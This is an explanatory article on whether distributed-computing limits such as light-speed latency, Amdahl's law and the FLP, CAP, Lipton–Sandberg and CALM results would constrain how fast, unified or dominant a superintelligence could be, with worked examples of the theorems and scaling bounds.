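# Whether distributed-computing limits meaningfully constrain superintelligence

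## What is the claim that distributed-computing limits constrain superintelligence?

Distributed computing is the branch of computer science that studies distributed systems, whose parts compute separately and coordinate only by sending messages, without instant access to each other's state. Bank networks and the clusters of chips that run today's AI models are both distributed systems. Researchers have proved that some kinds of coordination are impossible under certain conditions, and engineers have long found that adding machines to a job often speeds it up less than they hoped.

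A superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest, would probably run on very many such parts. Some writers conclude that the limits on distributed systems would cap how fast, unified or dominant a superintelligence could be. Others accept the limits but doubt that they matter much, because a well-organised system rarely needs all its parts to agree at once. The answer bears on whether advanced AI leads to one dominant system or many rivals, and on how quickly AI could improve itself.

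### Why a large mind is a distributed system

No signal travels faster than light. A processor running at 3 gigahertz completes three billion basic steps a second, and light travels about 10 centimetres during each one. A signal can therefore, in principle, cross a chip within one step. Across anything much larger, the sending processor will have started another step before the signal arrives.

Latency is the time a message takes to travel from one part of a system to another, and a round trip is the journey there and back. Cycle time is the time one part needs for one basic step. The delay ratio is the latency across the whole system divided by the cycle time of its parts. It is roughly the number of steps a part can take before a message sent from the far side reaches it.

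| Distance | One-way time at light speed | Delay ratio for 3 GHz processors | Round trip in the subjective time of a mind a million times faster than a human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (3 cm) | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.3 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Across a data centre (300 m) | 1 microsecond | 3,000 | 2 seconds |
| To the far side of the Earth (20,000 km) | 0.067 seconds | 200 million | 1.5 days |
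| Earth to Moon (384,000 km) | 1.3 seconds | 4 billion | 1 month |
| Earth to Mars (55 to 400 million km) | 3 to 22 minutes | 550 billion to 4 trillion | 12 to 85 years |

Real networks are slower because light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and switches add further delays. The last column is based on an idea from the engineer Keith Henson. Henson (2012), in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, gives waits of three days for the far side of the Earth and two months for the Moon, about twice as long as the arithmetic yields.

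The ratio also depends on which step one counts. A human response takes about a tenth of a second, which *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) attributes to the size of the brain and the speed of its nerve signals. For a mind with that cycle time, the delay ratio to the far side of the Earth is below one. If the same mind ran a million times faster, the ratio would be about 670,000. Speeding up a mind therefore raises the ratio just as enlarging it does, so a fast mind in one building can face delays as long, relative to its cycle time, as those of a slow mind that spans a planet.

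The claim also applies to systems smaller than planet-sized computers. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel, much as today's language models do. They also list the links between thousands of chips among the bottlenecks on current hardware, because moving data can take longer than computing with it. Teams of AI agents already face coordination problems. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) observes that these teams face the question behind his own years of systems research, which is how independent processes coordinate when some of them fail.

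### Two offices and one booking

Suppose a concert hall sells its dates through two offices, one in Madrid and one in Wellington, almost opposite each other on the globe. Each office keeps its own copy of the diary. A promoter asks the Madrid office for 12 June, and its diary shows the date as free. The clerk cannot know whether a colleague in Wellington sold it a twentieth of a second ago, because news of the sale could not have reached Madrid yet.

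She can confirm at once and risk selling the date twice, or she can message Wellington and keep the promoter waiting for a reply. Computer scientists call her problem consensus, which means getting all working parts of a system to settle on one value that one of them proposed. Here the value is the buyer's name. Consistency is the degree to which all parts see the same up-to-date shared data, so the diaries are inconsistent while one shows a sale and the other does not.

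If the cable breaks, the system splits into groups that cannot reach each other, which is called a partition. Waiting does not help during a partition, so the Madrid clerk must either stop selling or sell without knowing what her colleague has sold. Even without a break, she cannot tell from silence whether her colleague is slow or absent. The CAP theorem and the FLP theorem prove what no protocol can guarantee in such situations.

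The hall's owner can get around most of this. The concert is months off, so waiting an eighth of a second does the promoter no harm. Slack is this spare time between when a decision could be made and when it is needed. The owner could also let Madrid sell the even dates and Wellington the odd ones. Each clerk then has local autonomy, the freedom to decide and act without first consulting the whole, and double booking cannot happen even with the cable down. However, a Madrid customer who wants an odd date still has to wait for Wellington.

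### Serial and parallel work

Dividing up a job can disappoint even when messages travel instantly. Some steps have to follow one another, because each needs the result of the one before. The share of a task made up of such steps is its serial fraction. The rest is parallel work, which many processors can do at the same time. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued the point in 1967, relates the two:

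S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here S is the speedup over a single processor, p is the share of the work that can run in parallel, n is the number of processors, and 1 − p is the serial fraction. If a job needs 100 hours on one processor and 95 of those hours can run in parallel, 100 processors cut the parallel part to 0.95 hours. The serial part still takes 5 hours, so the whole job takes 5.95 hours, a speedup of about 16.8. With a million processors the speedup is just under 20, and no number of processors can raise it past 20.

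The formula leaves out communication, so a real system whose parts have to exchange results usually does worse. It also holds the size of the job fixed, but people with more computers often take on larger jobs. Finally, it covers only the effect of adding processors. Making each processor ten times faster also shortens the serial steps, so the whole job runs ten times faster.

### Kinds of superintelligence, and what they might lead to

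Much of the vocabulary for the AI side of the question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), he left open what a superintelligence runs on and named a set of networked computers as one possibility. He excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because they are much worse than a human brain at some things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He was therefore already treating slow response as a reason not to count a large collective as an intellect.

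His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. In a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom imagines a copy of a human brain in software. At ten thousand times human speed it writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it gets through a millennium of intellectual work in a working day.
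- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that divide into parallel parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster at the work they can do.

Distributed-computing limits affect these forms of superintelligence differently. The serial fraction of the work and communication overhead both directly limit the collective form. A speed superintelligence avoids much of that if it fits in a small space, but the faster it thinks, the longer a signal seems to it to take to cover a given distance. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom estimates that digital components are about ten million times as fast as neurons, and that signals travel between them about two million times as fast as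 between neurons. On those figures, communication delays in a brain-sized computer would be about five times as long, relative to the speed of its components, as they are in a brain.

It is less clear how these limits apply to the quality of thinking. *Superintelligence*, Pollock's notes on Bostrom's book, reproduces an extract in which Bostrom suggests that a loosely integrated collective might be unable to solve problems whose parts depend on each other so heavily that nobody can check the steps separately. If he is right, the hardest thinking has to happen in a compact system.

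A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, whatever its internal structure. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) requires that it be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which several powerful agents coexist and none controls the rest.

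An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI speeds up the research that makes AI better. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, covers takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

### The argument

The case for a meaningful constraint has four premises:

1. A mind of great size or great speed is a distributed system.
2. The parts of a distributed system must either wait for one another's messages or act on old information, so distribution brings delay and disagreement.
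3. Delay and disagreement limit how fast such a mind can think and act as a whole, and how far it stays one agent.
4. Those limits are tight enough to change which agents prevail and how fast AI improves.

Almost everyone accepts premises 1 and 2, which follow from the speed of light and from what a message is. Premises 3 and 4 are claims about amounts. A real limit changes nothing if it is far above anything a mind needs, so the argument needs numbers, or at least a reason to think the limit is close to the level at which systems compete.

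Writers who make the argument also differ on what the limits would cap. The most modest claim is that they cap speed. Takahashi, a researcher at RIKEN in Japan, holds that the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast it can respond, and he reads the CAP and FLP theorems as limits on how fast a group of cooperating copies can guarantee a response. He concedes that a system can often avoid the problem if it is able to wait. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, includes the speed of light in a broader argument that intelligence may run into fundamental limits, though he allows that the physical limits on electronic machines are probably far above those on brains.

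A different claim is that these limits constrain a mind's unity, so that past a certain size or speed, one mind becomes several. Henson doubts that a large mind can "be of one mind" when much of it does not know the current situation. Oblinger, in *Federated Minds*, adds that the number of communication pathways among closely collaborating threads grows with the square of the number of threads. A thousand threads have 499,500 possible pairs, and ten thousand have about 50 million. He concludes that a mind can grow beyond some point only by using independent agents, which it must then keep aligned with one another.

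Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) discuss minds on an astronomical scale in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*. They estimate latencies of about ten minutes for a swarm of computers around a Sun-like star, and of days to years for one around a supermassive black hole. They suggest that latency may matter more than available power in determining whether such a swarm is a single intelligence or a loose federation.

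The worry predates the current wave of AI. On a mailing list in May 2001, Lee Corbin proposed that large speedups would cut minds off from one another much as cosmological horizons do. Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Tipler's Conjectures*, replied that the two effects were not the same, though the communication delays would be "irritating".

The most ambitious version of the claim is that the limits cap competitive advantage. This does not follow from the other two versions, because delays that affect every rival equally leave their ranking unchanged. Supporting it requires showing that the limits constrain the larger or leading agent more, so that adding computers stops being worthwhile before it yields dominance. Takahashi argues for something close to this and uses it in a set of scenarios for the future of machine intelligence.

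### The reply

Set out in the same form, the reply runs:

1. A large or fast mind is a distributed system.
2. Its parts must wait or use old information whenever a decision depends on recent events far away.
3. Few decisions do. Hierarchy keeps most exchanges between near neighbours, local autonomy lets parts act without asking, and slack absorbs most of the waiting that remains. The whole therefore loses little speed or unity.
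4. Any remaining loss counts only in comparison with rivals, who face the same physics, or with humans, who think far more slowly. It does not decide who prevails, and it slows the improvement of AI only a little.

So the reply is an objection to premise 3, which infers a serious limit on the whole mind from delay and disagreement. Its last line is a fallback objection to premise 4, for readers who think some serious limit remains.

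*Superintelligence 5* illustrates local autonomy with a thief who steals chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can step in as fast as any individual could, without consulting head office. But that quick response involves no extra problem-solving by the company, which did its thinking months or years earlier when it wrote the procedures. Local autonomy saves time here because somebody foresaw the situation. It is much less clear how well local autonomy would serve a mind facing a new situation and an equally fast opponent.

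Genewein and colleagues offer a related reason for optimism about large collectives. Human organisations need deep hierarchies because people communicate slowly, whereas copies of one AI could exchange so much data that an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee. This argument concerns bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. More bandwidth does not reduce the time a signal takes to reach the far side of the Earth, so the argument addresses Oblinger's crowded pathways more than Henson's delays.

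Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain many independent agents with their own goals, which weakens the link between unity and dominance. His book also describes a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal. Such a group would avoid the conflicts of purpose found in human groups (extract in Pollock). But its members could still have different information, just as two clerks with the same intentions can both sell 12 June if neither knows about the other's sale.

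The fallback against premise 4 relies on machines being much faster than people. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that digital minds could think at least 10,000 times faster than humans. The estimate allows for a thousand sequential transistor operations per neural spike. They add that even a strong advantage in one or two respects may be decisive. A mind that lost 90% of a 10,000-fold speed advantage to coordination would still think a thousand times faster than its human opponents, but it would not have this advantage over another AI with the same hardware.

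Engineers who work with AI agents tend to take a position between the camps. *Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a blog post about teams of AI programmers, is subtitled "AGI can't save you from it" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI of about human level). Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8*, agrees that these teams face the same coordination problems as other distributed systems, and notes that language-model agents also have their own problems, such as hallucination. He advises adapting existing distributed-systems tools, which treats the limits as something to engineer around.

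A few critics dispute the limits themselves. *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) contends that textbooks mistake the famous impossibility results for laws of nature, when they follow from the modelling assumption that information flows only forward in time from sender to receiver. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a less radical argument about a related question, whether the large amount of computation that hard problems require will keep AI weak. It responds that such claims overlook extra resources, constant factors and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Even if both objections were right, signals still could not travel faster than light, so the travel times would remain.

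## What do the theorems about agreement and consistency rule out?

Writers who think distribution limits a large mind usually cite the FLP and CAP theorems. Both are correct, but they rest on assumptions about the network that might not hold in a well-built machine, and neither involves the speed of light. The Lipton–Sandberg bound and the CALM theorem are less famous but more relevant. The first relates the speed of a shared memory to the distance it covers, and the second identifies the computations that need no coordination.

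### FLP: agreement when one part may crash

In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, which proved the result now called FLP, after their initials. It shows that no deterministic protocol (one that leaves nothing to chance) can guarantee consensus if messages may take arbitrarily long and a single process (one computing part) may crash. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), this settled a dispute that had run for five to ten years. Researchers already knew how to reach consensus in synchronous systems, where delays have known limits.

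Most of the assumptions make the protocol's task easier. The network delivers every message exactly once. At most one process crashes, and it stops without first sending false messages. The processes only have to agree on one bit, and the protocol counts as successful if even one of them eventually decides. The only restriction on the outcome is that both 0 and 1 must be possible, which excludes the trivial protocol that always picks 0.

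The difficulty arises because nothing limits how long a message takes or how slowly a process runs, and the processes have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time-outs. A process therefore cannot tell whether another process that is silent has failed or is just slow. It may wait for ever for a reply, but if it goes ahead without one, the other process may only have been slow and may already have acted on different information.

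The proof follows the system from one configuration to the next, where a configuration is the state of every process plus all the messages in transit. Call a configuration undecided if the system could still end at either 0 or 1. The argument has three steps:

1. Some starting configuration is undecided. Suppose instead that the starting bits always fixed the outcome. Take a start that leads to 0 and a start that leads to 1, and turn the first into the second by changing one process's bit at a time. Somewhere along the way the outcome flips, between two starts that differ only in the bit of one process, p. Now let p crash before it sends anything. The other processes face the same situation in both cases, so they must reach the same decision in both, which contradicts the flip.
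2. An undecided system can deliver any waiting message and still be undecided, perhaps after delivering some others first. Suppose instead that delivering message m always settled the outcome. Then there would be two configurations, one step apart, such that delivering m leads to 0 from one and to 1 from the other. If that step and the delivery of m involve different processes, their order makes no difference, so the system would reach the same configuration either way. If they involve the same process, let it fall silent. The others must still decide without it, and when it wakes up, their one decision would have to match both 0 and 1.
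3. Repeat step 2 for ever, giving each process its turn and always delivering its oldest message. Every message arrives, and the system never decides.

No process crashes in this endless run, but the protocol still can't wait to hear from every process, because one might crash. If the processes and the network were completely reliable, agreement would be straightforward. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that works if every crash happens before the start and a majority of processes are alive, so the problem comes specifically from the possibility of a crash while the protocol is running.

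The theorem does not establish how often an endless run would occur. Such a run requires messages to keep arriving in an order that prevents agreement, and most systems have nothing that would cause this. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result did not show such problems to be unsolvable in practice. They took it as a reason to model timing more realistically, or to require termination only with probability 1.

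### Ways round FLP

In Michael Ben-Or's randomised protocol, published in 1983, processes exchange their preferred values in rounds. A process decides once it sees enough support for one value, adopts a value that has some support, and flips a coin if it sees none. No two processes decide on different values, and the chance that they are still undecided shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by. An endless run is still possible, just as a fair coin could land heads for ever. The protocol can be slow in large groups because it may have to wait until all the processes' coins match. Five coins all match once in 16 tosses on average, and twenty coins once in 524,288. Other protocols avoid this by giving all the processes a common coin.

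Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer took the other route in 1988, with a model they called partial synchrony. Real networks usually deliver messages on time but have bad spells. In one version of the model, message delay has a limit, but nobody knows what it is. In another, the limit is known but takes effect only after some unknown moment. Consensus is possible in both versions if fewer than half of the processes crash. The protocols never produce disagreement, even during a bad spell. They may fail to decide during one, but they do decide once messages have arrived on time for long enough.

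Paxos, which Leslie Lamport published in 1998, is the best-known practical protocol of this kind. In a system of five machines, one acts as leader and asks the others to promise to ignore earlier leaders. Once it has three promises, counting its own, it proposes a value, which becomes final when three machines have accepted it. Any two groups of three out of five share a member, so a later leader always learns of a value that may already be final and must propose it again. Two machines can crash without stopping the system. The FLP problem remains because rival leaders can keep interrupting each other, but engineers make this very unlikely by adding random pauses.

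How long Paxos takes depends on where the machines are. With five machines, an established leader needs one round trip to the two nearest machines to reach a decision. If three of the five are in one data centre on Earth and two are on the Moon, the three on Earth can in principle agree within a few microseconds. If one of those three then fails, every later decision needs a machine on the Moon and takes at least 2.6 seconds. FLP holds equally in both cases, so it cannot be the reason the second is a million times slower.

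### CAP: consistency when the network splits

Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured in 2000 that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They use a strict form of consistency, now usually called linearizability, in which the system behaves as if there were only one copy of the data and each operation happened at a single instant. Availability means every request to a working node gets a response. Partition tolerance means consistency and availability both hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

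The proof needs only two nodes, such as the two booking offices. Both diaries show 12 June as free when the cable breaks. A promoter books the date in Wellington, and availability requires Wellington to confirm. Later another promoter asks Madrid whether the date is free, and availability requires Madrid to answer. Madrid has received the same information as if Wellington had sold nothing, so it must give the same answer, that the date is free. But consistency requires it to answer that the date is taken, because Wellington confirmed the sale before the second promoter asked. No protocol can prevent this, because Madrid cannot learn of the sale while the cable is broken.

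A system can have any two of consistency, availability and tolerance of network splits if it gives up the third. A single central diary that every office consults is consistent, but an office that loses contact with it must stop answering. Web caches always answer but may serve old pages. If the network never splits, the central diary is both consistent and available.

Clocks ease the trade-off between consistency and availability. Without them, a node cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one. Gilbert and Lynch show that, in this case, a system that always answers cannot guarantee consistency even when every message arrives. With timers and a known limit on delay, a node can query the central diary, wait for one round trip plus processing time, and use its own copy only if no reply comes. Its answers are then out of date only when the network has lost a message.

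Availability in the CAP proof has no time limit, so a system that replied after a year would count as available, though people often take CAP to be about speed. Kleppmann (2015) complained that CAP has no bearing on response times, which often matter more to a database's users than its tolerance of network faults.

A related trade-off applies even when nothing has failed. A service that keeps copies of its data in several cities must get each update to every copy. It can send updates to all the copies at once, but the copies must then agree on an order or their contents will diverge. It can send them to one master copy first, in which case distant readers either wait for the master or read a nearby copy that may be out of date. Or it can accept updates at whichever copy is closest and resolve conflicts afterwards. Each design either adds delay or lets somebody see old data. Database engineers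 abbreviate the combined rule as PACELC: during a partition (P), choose between availability (A) and consistency (C); else (E), choose between latency (L) and consistency (C). Partitions are fairly rare, but the choice between latency and consistency arises with every update.

### The Lipton–Sandberg bound: how long a read and a write must take

PACELC identifies a trade-off but puts no number on it. A number comes from work on shared memory, which lets programs on separate machines read and write common data as if it were all in one place. Sandberg and Lipton (1988), in *PRAM*, proposed a shared memory that could become inconsistent, and argued that this made it simpler, faster and cheaper than its rivals. Attiya and Welch, in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, later formalised and strengthened their lower bound for memories that do stay consistent:

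r + w ≥ d

Here r and w are the worst-case times for a read and a write, and d is the worst-case time for a message to travel between any two machines.

The bound holds even for sequential consistency, which is weaker than linearizability. Under sequential consistency, all operations appear to happen in a single order that preserves the sequence of each process's own operations but need not match real time. Jepsen, which tests databases, explains that a process in such a system may read data that is arbitrarily out of date.

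Suppose the memory holds two values, x and y, both 0. A program in London sets x to 1 and then reads y. At the same moment, a program in Sydney sets y to 1 and then reads x. If a write and a read together take less time than a message between the cities, both programs finish before a message from either can reach the other. London therefore reads y as 0, and Sydney reads x as 0. No single order of events can produce these results, because whichever read comes second must come after both writes and should have returned 1. To keep its results consistent with a single order, the memory must make at least one program wait long enough for a message to arrive from the other city.

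London and Sydney are about 17,000 kilometres apart along the surface. Light would cover that distance in 57 milliseconds in a vacuum and in about 85 in glass fibre. A read and a write together must therefore take at least 57 milliseconds, or about 170 million steps of a 3-gigahertz processor. For a mind that runs a million times faster than a human's, that delay is equivalent to nearly 16 hours, or almost a full day over fibre.

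Attiya and Welch show that with perfectly synchronised clocks, a designer can make reads instant if writes take the message delay d, or writes instant if reads take d. Instant reads would suit a mind that consults its memory constantly and changes it rarely, because it would wait only when it learned something that its distant parts had to share.

With imperfect clocks, linearizability is slower than sequential consistency. If message delays vary by an amount u, a linearizable read takes at least u/4 and a linearizable write at least u/2. For a link whose delay varies between 85 and 105 milliseconds, the minimums are 5 milliseconds for a read and 10 for a write. Sequential consistency allows one of the two to be instant, but the other can then take up to twice the maximum message delay. *On Composition and Implementation of Sequential Consistency (Extended Version)* (2016) extends the comparison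 to systems with no timing limits and with machines that may crash.

The bound limits how soon one operation can finish, but implies little about how many can finish per second. Attiya and Welch's model allows each process only one outstanding operation at a time, but a real system could pack a million updates into one message and wait 57 milliseconds for all of them. The bound also does not apply to memory that isn't sequentially consistent. Sandberg and Lipton maintained that standard programming techniques could avoid any problems caused by the inconsistency in their own design.

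### When a deadline acts like a broken cable

CAP applies when messages are lost, which is rare in a healthy network. It becomes relevant to fast minds when they face a deadline. Suppose the cable between Madrid and Wellington works perfectly, but each office must answer every customer within 20 milliseconds. Wellington takes a booking and confirms it at the 20th millisecond. A promoter asks Madrid about the same date one millisecond later, so Madrid must reply by the 41st. A message from Wellington takes at least 66 milliseconds to arrive, so Madrid must answer without knowing about the booking, as it did when the cable was cut. The two-node proof therefore applies without changes.

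A message that arrives after the deadline is as useless for that decision as one that never arrives. Consistency can't be guaranteed when the total time allowed for the write and the read is less than the message delay, which is the Lipton–Sandberg condition again. The timers that restore consistency in Gilbert and Lynch's model also stop helping, because a node must wait for a round trip before it gives up on a reply, and a shorter deadline forces it to give up every time.

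Consensus is impossible if the deadline falls before any message can arrive, even if nothing crashes, and the proof is simpler than FLP's. Suppose London proposes 0 and Sydney proposes 1. London must decide 0, because Sydney may also have proposed 0, and then 0 would be the only permissible decision. By the same reasoning Sydney must decide 1, so they disagree. The argument also covers randomised protocols, because coin flips give London no information about Sydney's proposal.

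The distance at which this happens depends on the deadline, measured in processor steps. If a part runs at 3 gigahertz and has to act within 1,000 steps of an event, no signal from more than 100 metres away can reach it in time. The far ends of a 300-metre data centre, with a delay ratio of 3,000, are in effect partitioned for that decision, though they are fully connected for one due in a millisecond. An Earth–Mars system is partitioned for any decision due in less than 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are.

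A deadline is still milder than a real break in communication. During a break, a part may learn nothing about the other side for an unknown period. With latency alone, news keeps arriving, and each part has a complete picture of the other side as it was a known time ago. The missing information is always the most recent, so a deadline does harm only if the right decision depends on something that has just happened far away. Designers can often avoid that dependence, as with the odd and even dates.

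### CALM: which computations need no coordination

Whether a decision depends on distant events in this way is partly a fact about the task. Hellerstein (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, written with Peter Alvaro, asks which problems a distributed system can solve consistently without any coordination. The answer is the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity". A program P is monotonic if extra input can only add to its output:

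if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

The theorem is that monotonic programs, and only those, can run on a distributed system without coordination and still give consistent results. Results are consistent here if the final result is the same whatever order the messages arrive in, even if some machines are out of date along the way.

Hellerstein illustrates this with two similar-looking jobs. The first is finding deadlocks in a database. One transaction may be waiting for a second, which is waiting for a third, which is waiting for the first, so none of them can proceed. Each machine sees only some of these waiting relationships, so the machines share this information with each other. As soon as any machine has enough information to identify a full circle, it can announce a deadlock, because no later information will remove the circle.

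The other job is garbage collection, which means finding stored objects that no running program can reach any more, so that the system can reuse their space. A machine that finds no path to an object cannot safely delete it, because another machine may hold the link that completes a path. Before deleting anything, the machine has to confirm that it has received reports from every other machine.

The theorem counts this need to hear from everybody as coordination. It does not count messages that only carry data, since placing the data differently would make them unnecessary. Even if all the data were on one machine, the garbage collector there would still have to query the others to check whether they had anything to add. A monotonic program can skip this check because new data never forces it to retract a result. Hellerstein conjectured the theorem in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues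 proved it for networks of machines that run database queries. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) gives another proof, in terms closer to those used in the rest of distributed computing.

CALM also shows that monotonic programs can have all three of Brewer's CAP properties, if consistency is judged by results. These programs need no coordination, so they can keep running during a partition and combine their results afterwards. Given the link between deadlines and partitions, they also tolerate short deadlines. They can act on the messages they have received, and late messages won't invalidate anything they have already announced.

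The original theorem covered tasks with one right answer for each input, but many decisions have several acceptable answers, as long as everyone chooses the same one. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to these decisions using the idea of a commitment, a decision that irrevocably rules out some outcome that no outcome still possible could replace. In an election with three voters and two candidates, officials who have received one ballot for each candidate can announce "no majority yet" without making a commitment, because a later winner only adds to that announcement. If the announcement has to be final, they must close the polls and exclude the third ballot. Requiring a final announcement therefore makes coordination necessary, even though the ballots and the rule for counting them are the same.

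Hellerstein finds three recurring kinds of task that require a commitment: putting simultaneous events in order, choosing among competing values, and closing off an input before it arrives. But a commitment forces separate parts of a system to communicate only if more than one of them could make it. Each voter, for example, commits to a candidate alone, and a partition between voters does no harm because their ballots cannot conflict.

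Applied to a mind, this theorem, unlike the others, separates thinking that needs little coordination from thinking that needs more. Collecting observations, searching for a counterexample and deducing theorems from fixed axioms are all monotonic, so a thousand separated parts could work on them and pool their findings whenever messages got through. Concluding that no counterexample exists is not monotonic, because it requires a report from every part of the search. Choosing one plan when several parts have proposed different ones is not monotonic either. A widely spread mind could therefore explore without much coordination, but it would have to wait, or risk contradicting itself, whenever it settled a question for the whole mind.

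The proportion of such questions matters a great deal, but CALM doesn't provide an estimate of it. Hellerstein notes that the theorem also doesn't show how to find a monotonic version of a task, even where one exists. Coordination can slow systems down over short distances too. Hellerstein cites measurements in which leading data stores on multiprocessor machines spent up to 90% of their time waiting for coordination, while a store designed to avoid it ran more than a hundred times faster.

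Some useful work doesn't need to meet the theorem's strict standard. "Hogwild!" describes a method for training machine-learning models in which processors update shared parameters without coordinating, and proves that the method converges to an optimum wherever the fully coordinated version does. The order of the updates affects the path, but the result is good enough in any order.

### Limits on guarantees and limits on speed

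A useful test for each result is whether moving the parts closer together would weaken it.

| Result | What it limits | When it applies | Effect of halving every distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLP | The guarantee that consensus finishes | Delays have no limit and a process may crash | None |
| CAP | The guarantee that every request gets a consistent answer | The network loses messages between groups | None |
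| CALM | The guarantee of a consistent result without coordination | The task is not monotonic | None on which tasks need coordination, though coordinating takes less time |
| Lipton–Sandberg | The speed of reads and writes | The memory is sequentially consistent | Halves the minimum time |
| Consensus under a deadline | The speed of agreement | The deadline is shorter than the message delay | Halves the shortest workable deadline |

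FLP and CAP are the two theorems that people most often misread as speed limits. A protocol can be subject to FLP and still decide within microseconds on almost every run, and a service can satisfy CAP's definition of availability while being uselessly slow. Takahashi's reading of CAP as a speed limit works once a deadline is added, and the limit then comes from distance and can be calculated.

The argument from FLP is harder to repair, because the theorem assumes message delays with no upper limit, and the speed of light sets only a lower limit. FLP would apply to a rack of machines with erratic delays, but not to a planet-sized mind with dependable links and a known maximum delay.

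## How large and how fast can one tightly connected mind be?

A mind is tightly connected if every part can affect every other part within a few of the mind's cycles. A human brain is tightly connected in this sense, unlike a city full of people. Even with reliable links, the speed of light limits how large such a mind can be, and this limit shrinks as the mind runs faster. Heat sets another size limit, which is often lower.

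### How many processors can help with one answer

Suppose a processor receives a question and must answer it within time T. It can ask other processors for help, but the request has to reach them and a reply has to come back. Only processors within a distance of cT/2 can contribute, where c is the speed of light. If each cubic metre of the machine holds ρ processors, the number that can help is at most

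N = ρ × (4/3)π(cT/2)³ = (π/6)ρc³T³

Doubling the time allowed for an answer doubles the radius within which computers can contribute, so eight times as many could take part. With a microsecond to answer, computers up to 150 metres away can contribute, and with a millisecond, those up to 150 kilometres away. With a tenth of a second, roughly a human response time, the radius is 15,000 kilometres. That is more than the Earth's diameter, so every computer on the planet could contribute if signals could travel in straight lines through the rock.

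Most of those helpers would have little time to work. A processor at distance r can compute only for T − 2r/c, and one at the edge has to reply the moment it receives the request. Together, the processors in the sphere can complete (π/24)ρfc³T⁴ steps, where f is the number of steps each processor takes per second. This is a quarter of what they could do if they all worked for the full time.

The total grows as the fourth power of T, so a job of W steps needs a time that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of W. Fisher (1988), in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, proved a general version. For a problem with I inputs, K outputs and W computations, on a machine that extends in d dimensions, the time is at least of the order of

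max(I^(1/d), K^(1/d), W^(1/(d+1)))

The first two terms are there because data also takes up space and has to travel in and out. Under the third, ignoring constant factors, a job of 10²⁴ operations needs at least a million time steps on a three-dimensional machine and a hundred million on a flat one. Amdahl's law would let 10²⁴ processors finish the same job in a single step if all of it could run in parallel. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) reviews the known physical limits on computers and finds most of them too loose to matter in practice, but he considers Fisher's reasonably tight.

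Theories of parallel computing that ignore distance can badly underestimate how long a computation takes. Vitanyi (1986), in *Non-Sequential Computation and Laws of Nature*, criticised the idea that a branching tree of processors could solve very hard search problems quickly by giving each candidate solution its own processor. A search with 150 yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁵⁰ candidates. If every processor passes the problem on to two more, the tree reaches all of them in 150 rounds. But if each processor fills a cubic micrometre, together they take up about as much space as the Sun, and light needs more than two seconds to get from the centre to the surface. With 300 choices, the radius would be about 80 million light years. In general, a machine with N processors needs time at least on the order of N^(1/3) to involve all of them, which is the T-cubed bound rearranged to give time.

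Wires make matters worse because they take up space. Vitanyi considered a popular kind of network in which each of 2ⁿ processors has direct links to n others, so that any message arrives within n hops. He proved a minimum for the average length of those links in three-dimensional space. For a billion processors, this means at least about 140 processor-widths of wire per processor. That minimum grows with the cube root of the number of processors, so in a large enough machine of this kind, wire takes up nearly all the space.

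In *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, Bilardi and Preparata (1993) found that once engineers reach the limits on signal speed and device size, the only machines that can keep growing are networks that link each module to its neighbours, such as a square mesh. They also concluded that hiding latency by working on something else while waiting for a reply eventually stops being feasible.

Their later paper, *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* (1995), is more favourable to large machines. It shows that with finite signal speed, p processors can sometimes be more than p times as fast as one. A lone processor with a large memory has to fetch much of its data from far away. If a hundred processors divide up the same memory, each can keep the data it needs close by and spend less time fetching it. This only works for jobs that mostly use local data.

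### Heat lowers the bound

The T-cubed bound assumes that every processor in the sphere can run at once. But their heat has to leave through the surface, which grows only as the square of the radius. Beyond a certain size, a solid ball of processors would therefore overheat unless some were switched off.

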